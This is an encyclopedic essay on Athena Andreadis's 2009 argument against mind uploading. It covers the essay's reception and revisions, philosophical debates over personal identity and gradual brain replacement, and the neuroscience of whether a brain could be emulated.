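# Athena Andreadis's essay against mind uploading, "Ghost in the Shell: Why Our Brains Will Never Live in the Matrix"

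## The essay, its author and its versions, 2009 to 2013

In *Ghost in the Shell: Why Our Brains Will Never Live in the Matrix* (2009), Athena Andreadis argued that nobody can move a mind out of the brain that produces it, because a copy in a computer would be a new person and the original would still die. She concluded that anyone who wants a very long life should hope for repair of the living brain instead.

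Andreadis is a Greek-born molecular neurobiologist who went to the United States at 18 on a scholarship to Harvard and then went to MIT. Her Scientific American author page lists her research subject as the mechanisms of dementia and "mental retardation", now called intellectual disability. Star Trek Book Club's *Athena Andreadis* lists a professorship at the University of Massachusetts and an earlier assistant professorship of neurology at Harvard. She also writes and edits science fiction. She wrote *To Seek Out New Life: The Biology of Star Trek*, and in 2013 she brought out an anthology of feminist space opera, *The Other Half of the Sky*. The essay draws on both careers, moving from stem cells to the television series *Dollhouse* and back within a few paragraphs.

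### Uploading and the Singularity in 2009

Mind uploading means recreating a particular person's mind in a computer or other artificial body, usually by scanning the brain. The scan would supply the data for a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. But engineers might one day emulate a brain perfectly without its owner surviving in the emulation, and Andreadis mostly cares about survival.

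Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists in 2009 also expected the Singularity, a point at which accelerating technology, above all machine intelligence, would change human life beyond recognition. Its best-known proponent was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, considered the story dramatic, simple and wrong. He described the idea as exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion, with conscious superintelligences and nanorobots that mend people from inside their bloodstreams.

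Some neuroscientists did take uploading seriously. In *Silicon Immortality*, David Eagleman (2009) predicted that people would copy the brain's structure digitally, and download the conscious mind with it, well before anyone understood how brains work. The Blue Brain project, which was simulating a small piece of rat cortex, hoped for a virtual human brain within ten years, according to a July MetaFilter post, *a pink sliver of rat brain sat in a beaker* (2009). A few months after the essay appeared, in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Kenneth Hayworth (2010) imagined the present generation's grandchildren concluding in 2110 that their grandparents had died needlessly because they could not accept that they were physical machines.

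Doubts like Andreadis's were fairly common among scientists. Carl Zimmer reported in Scientific American (2010) that some considered the subject a reckless promise of false hope to the sick. Such doubts appeared less often in the transhumanists' own magazine, where Andreadis published hers.

That magazine was H+. Humanity Plus, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, launched it as a web quarterly in October 2008, KurzweilAI reported in *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008). Its editor, R. U. Sirius (the pen name of Ken Goffman), had co-founded the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000. Nanowerk reported more than 400,000 downloads of the first issue. The company Betterhumans took over as publisher from the second issue, according to Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)*. In his podcast's *December 17, 2008 Episode*, Stephen Euin Cobb (2008) introduced H+ as a magazine by transhumanists for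 transhumanists, and Sirius admitted to being one when Cobb questioned him. A reviewer of the Fall 2009 issue at Big Think (2009) called it "the voice of the singularity".

Still, Sirius was open to her work. His introduction to the first issue, reproduced in Weblogsky's *H+*, praises transhumanism for being more than a movement of "immortalists" and "singularitarians". Andreadis was not opposed to long life either. She told readers of the space blog Centauri Dreams that she had thought about these matters for decades because she wanted people to travel in space, and that she was one of the more optimistic biologists. In *Another Double Hit!*, a post on her blog Astrogator's Logs, she thanked Sirius warmly and promised a third article for H+.

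### The memory chip and the diagnosis

Andreadis begins by criticising transhumanists' taste for conventional engineering, which she says does clumsily what living things already do well. She counts enzymes as nanobots and lucid dreams as virtual reality. She then turns to an article about memory chips, whose main researcher had called brain cells "leaky bags of salt solution" and said that he needed no "grand theory of the mind" to fix what was essentially a signal-processing problem. She calls both remarks "not even wrong", a physicists' insult for claims too confused to be false.

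She does not name him. Both remarks come from Popular Science's *The Memory Hacker* (2007), a profile of Theodore Berger, a neural engineer at the University of Southern California. Berger was building a chip to do the work of damaged cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain crucial to forming memories, and the work later reached human patients. At the time, his chip modelled fewer than 12,000 neurons, while the magazine put the number in a human brain at about 100 billion. He wanted to help people with Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and stroke, and his mother had shown signs of hippocampal damage after a stroke. He laughed as he made the remark about salt solution. After the other remark, he added that a repairman can fix a CD player without understanding music.

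Nobody in the profile proposes uploading anyone. The physician Walt Schalick is the only person who mentions an "uploadable brain", and he says it is a long way off. Andreadis's example of transhumanist thinking is therefore a medical engineer trying to repair part of the brain in place. He wanted to use silicon and she would rather use cells, but his project is closer to what she recommends than to what she attacks.

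Andreadis concluded from the two remarks that many transhumanists dislike biology and hope to do without it, and she gave two reasons for their attitude. The first is that biological systems are "squishy", all blood, sweat and tears, which people deem "proper only for women and weaklings". The second is that the software of a living thing, unlike that of a silicon one, is inseparable from the hardware.

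Attributing squeamishness to people is a guess about their motives. It may be a good guess about some of them, but it has no bearing on whether uploading is possible, because a person can dislike bodies for silly reasons and still be right about what a computer could do. The list of motives also includes a claim about the world, that software and hardware are inseparable. If that is true, uploading fails regardless of how anyone feels about bodies. Two careless sentences from an engineer do not establish it, so Andreadis has to argue for it in the rest of the essay.

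### Slashdot, Centauri Dreams and the commenters at H+

H+ published the essay on 19 October 2009. Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, picked it up, and Andreadis said the funniest comment there was "Shhh. Nobody tell Kurzweil!" The blogger William Harryman reposted the first half on 24 October and was pleased to find someone writing against uploading in a transhumanist magazine.

Paul Gilster, who runs Centauri Dreams, gave the essay a friendly summary in *Notes & Queries 10/23/09* (2009). Uploading mattered to his readers because an uploaded crew could wait out a voyage between stars. Dozens of comments followed, and Andreadis answered many of them. When readers complained that she had passed too quickly over objections they cared about, she explained that H+ set a limit of 1,400 words and that she had already written nearly 1,700. She wanted to cover a lot of ground in that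 space, which largely explains why several of her claims get only one sentence each.

The commenters at H+ were rougher. Greg Fish described them in January 2010 in *transhumanists at h+ vs. a skeptical biologist*, a post on his blog, Weird Things. They included some well-known online promoters of the Singularity, such as Jake Cannell. According to a reader at Centauri Dreams, Cannell put forward a scenario in which a substitute replaces the brain bit by bit. Another commenter compared the discussion to cavemen debating whether stone weapons could solve "the cave-bear problem", and wrote that nobody has any idea what people will be able to do in 10,000 years.

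Fish conceded that the future is unknown but rightly denied that this is evidence for uploading. He wrote that trusting future people to clear away every obstacle is another way of pointing at the sky and expecting someone to answer your prayers. The caveman comparison does somewhat weaken Andreadis's practical objections, which depend on how good scanners and computers become, but it doesn't affect her main argument that a copy would be somebody else at any level of technology.

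Fish's own case was weaker than Andreadis's. He objected that computers do not work as brains do, and that imitating a brain would mean abandoning the von Neumann architecture, the standard design in which a processor fetches its instructions and data from a separate memory. But a computer can simulate things it does not resemble, as ordinary processors do when they run weather models. Fish proposed, much as she did, keeping the organic brain and surrounding it with robotic limbs, synthetic organs and computers that respond to thought.

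Andreadis continued to use the essay as her reply to arguments for uploading. In January 2011, readers of Futurismic, a blog about science fiction and the future, were discussing a dispute between Timothy B. Lee and the economist Robin Hanson. Lee held that nobody can emulate a natural system exactly, because it has no designer and no blueprint to copy; Hanson disagreed. Andreadis posted a link to the essay and wrote that Hanson, as an economist, had no credentials for discussing biology. Another reader rightly objected that this was not an argument. She also wrote that the problems with uploading are "intrinsic", which is the claim she needed to defend.

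### The 2011 reprint

That June, an essay by the science fiction author Charles Stross, "Three arguments against the singularity", prompted Andreadis to reprint her own. Stross agreed with her about most things. In the passages that Boing Boing quoted in *Skeptical take on Singularity*, he expected no runaway machine intelligence, and thought that uploading might arrive eventually but would set off "a holy war to end holy wars" before it became widespread. Andreadis was content with his essay until she reached his remark that uploading is not obviously impossible unless one is "a crude mind/body dualist". She reposted her essay on Astrogator's Logs as *Ghost in the Shell* and introduced it as "a recapitulation of basic facts".

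The reprint matches the 2009 text almost sentence for sentence. Copies on other blogs preserve the 2009 wording, including an October 2009 repost of *Ghost in the Shell* and a 2012 repost titled *The Human Brain versus the Matrix*. Compared with these copies, the reprint has one substantial cut and a handful of small changes.

In the passage that was cut, Andreadis wrote in 2009 that for a mind in a computer "processing at light speed will probably result in madness", since everything would seem to happen at once or in arbitrary order. A reader at Centauri Dreams called this "word salad". She replied that she knew her Lorentz equations, which relate time and distance for observers in relative motion in special relativity, and that processing at light speed "would collapse time" and abolish causality.

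This is a mistake. Relativity slows clocks that move fast relative to an observer, but a computer on a desk is not moving relative to the desk, however quickly signals cross its circuits. Other readers added that every physical process takes some time, and that an artificial brain would presumably have a clock to order its operations, as processors do now. If a mind did run much faster than a human one, the outside world would seem to it to move very slowly. The sentence was gone by 2011, though Andreadis did not mention the deletion in her introductory note.

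She also changed a line about new neurons. The 2009 version allows only for "a tiny bit of novel neurogenesis in the olfactory system", and the reprint adds "and possibly in the hippocampus". The original sentence was stricter than her own view, since in the October 2009 comments on Astrogator's Logs she had already described part of the hippocampus as one of the few regions where new neurons form. The correction matters a little because her argument that the brain is irreplaceable relies on neurons that last a lifetime.

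Elsewhere she used stronger language. She changed the "many transhumanists" who were uncomfortable with biology to "most transhumanists". In 2009 she had presented the article about Berger as something she happened to read, but she later called it "an exemplar of this mindset". She offered no new evidence for either change. She had also granted in the earlier text that uploading could leave behind "a detailed memorial or a clone-like descendant", but in the reprint she kept only the descendant.

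### "Floating Brains and Invasive Minds"

In 2013, Andreadis wrote a guest post for Scientific American, *Floating Brains and Invasive Minds*. The post is separate from the essay and reviews two pieces of research that had prompted headlines about mind melds and brains in jars.

Rajesh Rao and Andrea Stocco, of the University of Washington, had announced the first interface between two human brains. They recorded the sender's brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals at the scalp. The signal triggered a magnetic stimulator over the receiver's head, placed so that a pulse would make the receiver's right hand jerk. The hand hit the space bar, which fired a cannon in a video game.

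Andreadis objected that the experiment had sent a twitch from one person to the other, not a thought. The space bar is the largest key and the nearest to the fingers, and she bet that the trick would fail with one of the small function keys. She also asked for a control in which the experimenters would feed the stimulator some other EEG signal, or a simulated one, and see whether the hand still moved. If it did, the content of the sender's brain activity would have made no difference, and the apparatus would amount to an expensive on/off switch. She had not run the test, so her suspicion was unconfirmed, but it was the right test to ask for. She gave Rao credit for saying that this was not thought transfer, and mocked Stocco's idea that passengers might one day land a plane this way.

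The other study pleased Andreadis. In it, Madeline Lancaster and colleagues grew brain organoids, small balls of tissue that develop some features of an embryo's cortex. They grew them from either embryonic stem cells or induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary adult cells returned to a stem-cell state. The young neurons migrated into layers and fired in bursts, and nerve poisons altered the firing. The team also grew organoids from the skin cells of a patient with microcephaly, an abnormally small brain, caused by a mutation in a gene called CDK5RAP2. The gene's protein helps determine whether cells keep dividing or mature, and the patient's organoids differed from healthy ones in ways consistent with the disease.

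Andreadis valued this research as a way to study human brain disorders without using animals, whose brains differ from ours, or destroying embryos. She did not think that organoids would grow into working brains, even with scaffolding and a substitute for a blood supply, because they lack the surroundings in which a brain normally forms. She expected the research to lead to "better maintained brains in carbon bodies". When a reader of her repost at Astrogator's Logs noted how modest Lancaster's team had been compared with the publicity for the mind meld, she suggested that peer review might partly explain the difference, though it does not restrain everyone.

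## The argument that a copied mind is a different mind

Andreadis put her case against uploading into a single paragraph of *Ghost in the Shell*. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A particular mind is an emergent property of its specific brain, and nothing more. (An emergent property is one that a whole has because of how its parts work together, as water is liquid though no single molecule is.)
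2. Consciousness carries on through a transfer only if the transfer keeps that brain.
3. If the brain stays behind, the original mind still dies with its brain and body.
4. The copy starts to diverge from the original as soon as it is conscious.

She concludes that moving a mind is "intrinsically impossible", whatever the technology.

Her own wording is looser than this. She names two ways to live forever, keeping the brain working indefinitely and moving the brain into a new "container", and she calls the move impossible. But her argument would not apply to transplanting a whole living brain, because the original brain would be preserved. Her objections to brain transplants are practical, and in the comments at Astrogator's Logs she said that a living brain in a cloned body might be the most feasible way to extend life. She has to show that a mind can't be moved without its brain.

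### Maria and her copy

Suppose that a machine scans a woman called Maria at 9:00 without harming her, and at noon a computer starts running a copy of her mind. The copy remembers lying down in the scanner but has no memory of the next three hours, which Maria spent at work. By 12:05 the copy has met a technician and Maria has eaten a sandwich, so each has memories that the other lacks. If Maria dies of a heart attack at 18:00, it is hard to see how the copy's survival helps her.

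Andreadis is surely right that the copy here is not Maria, but the divergence she mentions does little to show this. Maria at 18:00 also differs from Maria at 9:00, yet she is the same person. Maria and the copy would also be two people even if they had never diverged. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity (being exactly alike) from numerical identity (being one and the same thing). In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. Chalmers would survive if someone killed the twin but not if someone killed Chalmers himself.

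Many proposals for uploading involve a scan that destroys the brain. Maria would then die at 9:00, perhaps under anaesthetic, and only the copy would exist at noon. Andreadis wrote that the original would "be aware of the death process", which need not be true here. To cover this case, her argument needs a further step, which Chalmers supplies. In his example, a harmless scan of Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally keeps Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is not. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

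Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, his "closest continuer". If BioDave exists, he is the closest continuer; if he doesn't, DigiDave is. The problem is that DigiDave's identity then depends on what happens to someone else, who may be in a different place.

Under a related rule, you survive a transfer only if exactly one later being is psychologically continuous with you. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, points out that Martians could be scanning him as he writes and running the result on a computer. The rule implies that he would then cease to exist mid-sentence, without any disruption to his thoughts, and a new person with false memories would finish the sentence. It is hard to believe that anyone could die that way.

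### What Andreadis grants to the copy

This argument allows the copy to be conscious. In the October 2009 comments at Astrogator's Logs, Andreadis said she tended to think a simulation would be conscious if it was complex enough. In her view, such a copy would be a full person, a clone made by an unusual method, so anyone who "data-mined" it for the original's benefit would face the moral problems of slavery. This is a large concession, since many opponents of uploading deny that a computer could be conscious.

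She also thought artificial intelligence "far likelier than uploading". When a reader asked whether it would be superior to humans, she reserved judgement, asked what "superior" meant, and said its makers would need time to fine-tune it. In a later comment under the reprint, she wrote that any artificial intelligence would be "completely different from us" and would have no inbuilt "niceness", because nobody can quantify niceness. That reason is doubtful, because a system can learn a trait from examples even if nobody has measured the trait. These comments don't affect her case about identity, since a machine could have a mind without being anyone who had lived before.

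In her one mention of the philosopher John Searle, Andreadis sets aside "a simulation that passes Searle's Chinese room test", but there is no such test. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he convinces people outside that he is fluent, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Andreadis probably meant the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The slip matters a little because Searle's argument, if it is right, counts against her own belief that a simulation could be conscious.

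### Stross, dualism and the missing premise

Stross's remark that only a crude dualist would find uploading obviously impossible provoked the 2011 reprint. CodeProject's repost of *Three arguments against the singularity* includes the remark in context. A mind/body dualist believes that the mind is non-physical. If a soul does the thinking, a scan of the brain will miss it. Stross expected a holy war for this reason, and explained in the comments that believers would either call an upload a soulless zombie or have to accept that there was never a soul to lose.

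Andreadis argues from materialism that uploading is impossible. She thinks a mind is only what a particular brain produces, so she sees nothing that could be moved elsewhere. That makes her a counterexample to Stross's sentence, if he meant it literally. But he had claimed little. He said that he could not prove uploading wouldn't work, that its prospects were poor, and that intelligence emerges from human physiology. He also suspected that the body would be harder to upload than the mind. In *Stross on Singularity*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complained that Stross had not made clear whether he disagreed much with the Singularity's supporters. Stross disagreed little with Andreadis, except about whether materialism rules uploading out.

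Other critics have turned the charge of dualism back on supporters of uploading. One, quoted in The New Atlantis, said that people who hope to transfer themselves treat the mind as "the functional equivalent of a soul". The criticism has some merit. Ray Kurzweil has suggested that he is a pattern of matter and energy that persists while the matter changes, like the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. Olson argues that, taken literally, this makes a person an abstract thing, like the arrangement of words that every copy of *Moby-Dick* shares. Abstract patterns do not change, so they cannot fall asleep and wake up as people do. Saying instead that a person is one particular instance of a pattern makes the person a physical object again, and does not explain how that object gets into the computer.

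Still, a materialist can believe in uploading. Keith Wiley (2018), in *Response to J. Bonilla's 'Your mind will never be uploaded'*, wrote that for people of a "physicalist, functionalist, and patternist persuasion" uploading is "inevitable". Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the job it does, whatever material does that job. A materialist must accept that a mind needs something physical, but can deny that it needs the same physical thing from one day to the next.

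Andreadis's word "property" makes this gap harder to close. Different things can share a property, as two round rings do, so if Maria's mind is a property of her brain, perhaps another brain could have it too. Andreadis presumably means the particular instance that belongs to Maria's brain, which can't leave it any more than a dent can leave a ring. But a believer in uploading will ask why Maria needs this instance rather than another exactly like it. Andreadis's only answer is that without the original brain "there will be no continuity of consciousness". That is the point in dispute, so her conclusion follows from her premises only because one of them already assumes it.

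Olson gives the argument Andreadis needed. He says people are material things, most likely organisms. A material thing can change all its parts gradually but not all at once, and moving it means moving at least some of its matter. That is why nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. Uploading someone in one go sends only information, so whatever wakes in the computer is not the person who was scanned.

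Olson adds a story about Wittgenstein. A British society wants a replica of the philosopher to question about his work, and would rather not put the real man through it. An Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract tourists. Both have the same brain scan. The Austrians could do nothing differently from the British, so if uploading worked, there would be no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and making a replica of him. Olson thinks this problem results from the deeper one about matter. His premise is open to challenge, and he discusses philosophers who hold that people are material things but can persist without material continuity. But the premise is at least a reason, and one that applies to shoes as well as to people, whereas Andreadis offers no comparable reason.

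### Whether survival is what matters

One could accept nearly everything Andreadis says and still deny that it matters, using an argument from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other. Yet if only one half had survived, we would probably say that the man had survived, and it would be strange to say that he died because the other half survived too.

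Parfit concluded that we should care about a relation he called R, roughly the continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than about identity. A person can stand in that relation to two successors at once. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for believers in uploading, since it means that Dave survives, in the sense that matters, as both BioDave and DigiDave. He admits that it raises awkward questions about whether both have the same rights.

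On this view, Maria at 9:00 has two futures, and the copy's is a perfectly good one. By 18:00 her position is worse, because the copy has no memory of her last nine hours. A follower of Parfit can answer that a sedative can erase an afternoon's memories, and nobody calls that death. The position is coherent, and Andreadis has no argument against it. She asks how we could live forever "while remaining recognizably ourselves to us". The copy would meet that standard, since it would recognise itself as Maria, but Andreadis then dismisses what the copy may think. Most people facing death would probably side with her. That shows what they want, but Parfit claims they have less reason to want it than they think.

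In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked philosophers whether a person survives if a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of the 1,016 who answered, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27 per cent "survival", according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

Respondents thus favoured Andreadis's conclusion by two to one, though not necessarily for her reasons. In the same survey, 67 per cent of those who answered a question about Searle's room said that it doesn't understand Chinese. Some philosophers may well have chosen "death" because they think an emulation would have no mind, a view Andreadis doesn't hold. The teletransporter question is probably a better guide to support for her argument, since the machine rebuilds the traveller's body out of new matter and so avoids any doubt about whether silicon can have a mind. The vote on that question was much closer,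 with 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival. Chalmers reports that survival led by 38 to 31 per cent in 2009, but PhilPapers warns against comparing the two surveys directly because they asked different populations.

People who hope to be uploaded see this differently. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents said they would care as much about themselves in 200 years, after a destructive upload, as they do now. The respondents are enthusiasts for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, but even the writer who reported the figure found it baffling.

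Philosophers still debate whether a person could survive being uploaded. Mariana Vale Taveira's 2025 thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *From Carbon to Silicon*, argues that they could. It opens with a dying patient who must choose between an upload that would run a new body and a dangerous brain transplant. Andreadis would have to recommend the transplant at almost any odds, because she argues that the upload would be a different mind.

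### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers also considers replacing the brain gradually rather than all at once. In his example, doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, for 100 months, with silicon circuits that do exactly the same work. It is hard to believe that any one of these operations kills him. But if he survives each of them, he is still there at the end, with no biological brain left. If he instead dies by degrees, we would have to worry that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains is slowly killing us too.

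Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Dave's consciousness would stay intact throughout than that it would disappear without anyone noticing. If it vanished suddenly, one tiny part would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, Dave would keep insisting that he saw colours as vividly as ever while his experience shrank to black and white, and he would be badly wrong about his own mind. Chalmers regards continuity of consciousness as an extremely strong reason to say that the same person is still there. Andreadis also set this continuity as the condition for survival.

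Chalmers then speeds the process up, from years to seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes a minute, it seems he should also survive one that takes a second, or no time at all, and an instant replacement looks much like a destructive scan. So Chalmers has one argument that uploading all at once is death and another that it is survival, and he admits that they can't both be sound. He leans towards survival but would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

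Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that it is a mistake to prefer gradual replacement. They imagine that both methods produce artificial brains identical down to the atom, and they link the two through a third case, in which every neuron is instantly replaced in place.

They first compare instant replacement with a scan. The obvious difference is distance, since a scan might produce a new brain across the room. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the living one, so even replacement in place moves each neuron's function by tens of microns. Over a whole brain, those shifts add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. They ask why a person should survive that but not a move of three metres.

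Wiley and Koene then consider the speed of replacement. Replacing a brain in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day would mean replacing a million a second. Anyone who thinks that slow replacement preserves a person and fast replacement kills him has to say at what speed he dies, or else explain how a brain could be 30 per cent the old person and 70 per cent a new one. Since no measurement of the finished brain could reveal the difference, they say the simpler theory is that speed doesn't matter, so either both methods preserve the person or neither does.

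This argument is clever, but it relies too much on the finished brains being alike. A forged banknote could match a real one atom for atom and still be a forgery because of where it came from. Wiley and Koene also describe minds as "entirely nonphysical" and concede that readers may find this dualistic, which rather supports the critic in The New Atlantis.

Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* gives a better answer. Olson had doubted whether anyone believes that gradual uploading is possible but all-at-once uploading is not, and Weber defends that belief. We already think that speed matters for ordinary things. If a garage replaces your car's parts over the years, it is still your car, but if the mechanics throw it away and build the same model from new parts, you have a new car.

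Weber explains this by immanent causation, which means that a lasting thing causes its own later states. When replacement is slow, old parts cause most of what happens next, and new parts become old ones as they settle into the working whole. If an object has 100 parts, a new part needs three units of time to settle in, and one part is replaced per unit, then 97 parts count as old after ten units. With five replacements per unit, 85 count as old, and with ten, 70 do. If every part is replaced at once, none count as old and the original object no longer exists.

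Weber argues that the same holds for brains. A slowly replaced brain is one object that turns from flesh into silicon, whereas an instant replacement or a scan produces a second object. Weber can't say exactly how fast is too fast, but nobody can say that about cars either. The argument is weakest on the settling-in period, which Weber assumes rather than derives. An artificial neuron might count as an old part from the first signal it passes on. Even so, Weber has shown that a person can reasonably fear being scanned and still accept slow replacement.

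That helps Andreadis against scanning but causes her serious trouble elsewhere. In *Ghost in the Shell* she accepts that new cells grown from embryonic stem cells might one day renew a brain, so long as each round is slow and small enough to keep consciousness continuous and to restore the existing connections. If such rounds went on long enough, few or none of Maria's original neurons would be left, and Andreadis would still call the result Maria. So "its specific brain" has to mean something that lasts while its parts change, not those particular cells. It is then unclear why the new parts must be cells rather than devices that took in the same signals as the lost neurons, sent out the same signals and altered their connections through experience in the same way.

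She can't reply that silicon would never support consciousness, because she thought that a complex enough simulation would be conscious. Saying that a mind's software is inseparable from its hardware doesn't help either, since a new cell is new hardware too. In the comments at Astrogator's Logs, she expected the human body to become a hybrid, and listed cochlear implants, artificial lenses and titanium hips next to pig heart valves and stem cells. So if she said that a device can never truly belong to a living organ, she would need to explain what makes a neuron different from a hip. The obvious explanation is that neurons produce the mind, but that again raises the question of whether a device could do the same.

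She might have a better case against versions in which the devices send their work by radio to a distant computer, as they may in Chalmers's account. A mind spread between a skull and a distant computer looks less like one continuing brain. But she doesn't discuss gradual replacement by artificial parts, though she says her argument "essentially takes care of all versions of mind uploading". Her remaining option is to argue that no device could ever do everything a neuron does. That may be true, but it is a claim about neurons and engineering, and she would have to defend it with evidence from biology.

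## Copying a brain into a computer, from 2009 to 2026

Andreadis thought her argument about identity ruled out every kind of uploading, but *Ghost in the Shell* adds some practical obstacles in case it did not. She argues that a brain's software is inseparable from its hardware, that a scan would have to be harmless and detailed enough to recreate the original, that neurons deteriorate within seconds once the brain's activity stops, and that a brain without a body would go insane. Evidence can settle these claims, though not the question of who the copy is, and neuroscientists have gathered a lot of it since 2009.

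### How much of the brain a copy needs

To support the claim about software, Andreadis points out that the brain forms along with the embryo and is already wired and working as a mind at birth, so nobody can put it in later "like an engine in a car chassis". That is true, but a scan would start from an adult brain with its wiring in place, so whoever built the copy would not have to repeat the growth.

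The claim also doesn't refute whole brain emulation, because the people planning it intend to model the hardware, cell by cell, and expect the mind to come with it. They don't intend to separate the software from the hardware. If the two are inseparable, the modellers have to copy more of the hardware, possibly more than any computer could handle. The dispute is therefore about how much detail the model needs.

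Timothy Lee and Robin Hanson argued over this point in January 2011. Lee's *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* starts from the fact that one computer can reproduce another perfectly. An old console game runs on a modern laptop because the console's engineers wrote a specification of every detail that matters, and a programmer can ignore the rest. The brain has no such specification, so anyone modeling it has to guess what to leave out, and Lee expected the small errors to grow as they do in weather forecasts.

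Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, replied that natural selection had shaped the brain, unlike the weather, to do a job. A signal processor has to keep a reliable relation between its inputs and outputs, so it must shield its signals from most of the other physical events inside it. Anyone copying it can ignore those events and needs only the few dimensions that carry signals and the rule by which each part turns inputs into outputs. Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which do not simulate the ear's tissue in detail. He added that people still function after a knock on the head, or on drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal.

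Lee's weather comparison is not a good one. A forecaster wants to know whether it will rain on Tuesday, but an upload of Maria needs only her memories and character. It need not do on Tuesday exactly what she would have done, since she would have acted a little differently herself after a bad night's sleep. As one of Lee's readers pointed out, models that can't forecast next month's weather still reproduce the climate well.

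Hanson's example of artificial ears is not much better. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee answered that engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they could build a new device to do this without scanning anybody's ear. Nobody understands what the brain does that well. Hanson had also set an easy goal. He wanted emulations that could replace most workers, and thought the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be enough. A model of Maria's brain could do competent accounting without remembering anything about her childhood, but she would hardly consider that survival.

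Lee's other example, protein folding, now looks weaker. Computer scientists believe that predicting a protein's folded shape is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Lee thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could do it accurately for most proteins. A reader had warned Lee at the time that the difficulty of the worst cases is a poor guide to the difficulty of typical ones. However, AlphaFold learned from many known structures and does not simulate folding, and nobody has a comparable collection of brains whose wiring and activity are both known.

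Andreadis's comment at Futurismic that the problems are "intrinsic" doesn't help decide between them. Neurons determine how much detail a model needs, but whether anyone can collect that detail depends a great deal on technology.

An experiment could settle the disagreement between Hanson and Lee. Researchers would build a model from a limited set of measurements of one animal, stop adjusting it, and then test whether it predicts what that animal's neurons do in new situations, including after someone switches a few of them off. The model should also reproduce something the animal has learned. Hanson is right if wiring and cell types are enough to pass these tests. If the predictions keep failing until the modellers add receptors, then hormones, then individual molecules, Lee is right for practical purposes.

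In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones argues that to know the state of a brain, you would need to know which molecules are where, how many there are and what state they are in. He observes that no two phone processors are identical at the atomic level, yet they all run the same programs because engineers designed their circuit elements with clear thresholds. He sees no such "digital abstraction layer" in the brain, where processing information constantly remodels the synapses that do the processing.

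This is a much better argument for inseparability than anything in Andreadis's essay, but Jones goes too far when he says that without a designer there is no reason to expect a clean layer. A neuron either fires or it doesn't, which is a threshold of sorts, and natural selection favours brains that work reliably despite the constant jostling of their molecules. Jones is confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded, but he is careful to suggest only tentatively that quantum randomness might make uploading impossible in principle.

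### What a connectome records and omits

In the 2011 text, Andreadis asks only that a scan be non-destructive and have a resolution that "will indeed recreate the original". She never specifies what the scan would have to capture, and she mentions neither connectomes nor glia.

Nobody can yet scan a brain harmlessly at that resolution. Magnetic resonance imaging works on a living brain but shows details of about a millimetre, while the thinnest fibres are thousands of times finer. To make a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, researchers fix a dead brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, or mill its surface away layer by layer. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Many supporters of uploading accept a destructive scan, so the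 demand for a harmless one adds little to Andreadis's case.

The demand for enough detail is more serious. An electron microscope shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it doesn't directly show how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or what electrical properties each neuron has. Hayworth (2015) argues in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* that the size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength. That helps, but synapse size doesn't show the effects of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can alter how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring.

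A connectome also omits plasticity, because it records connections at one moment but not the rules by which experience changes them. Andreadis wrote that axons and synapses "make and unmake us as individuals" and stay plastic as long as their neurons last. An upload built from wiring alone might keep old memories but be unable to form new ones.

Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, may also matter. Benjamin Deneen's group at Baylor College of Medicine reported in 2024 that learning activates particular astrocytes, a type of glia, in the mouse hippocampus. When the researchers later reactivated those astrocytes, the mice recalled the memory, and deleting a gene from the same astrocytes impaired recall. So astrocytes take part in remembering, but they might only help the right neurons fire, without holding any information that a scan of the neurons would miss.

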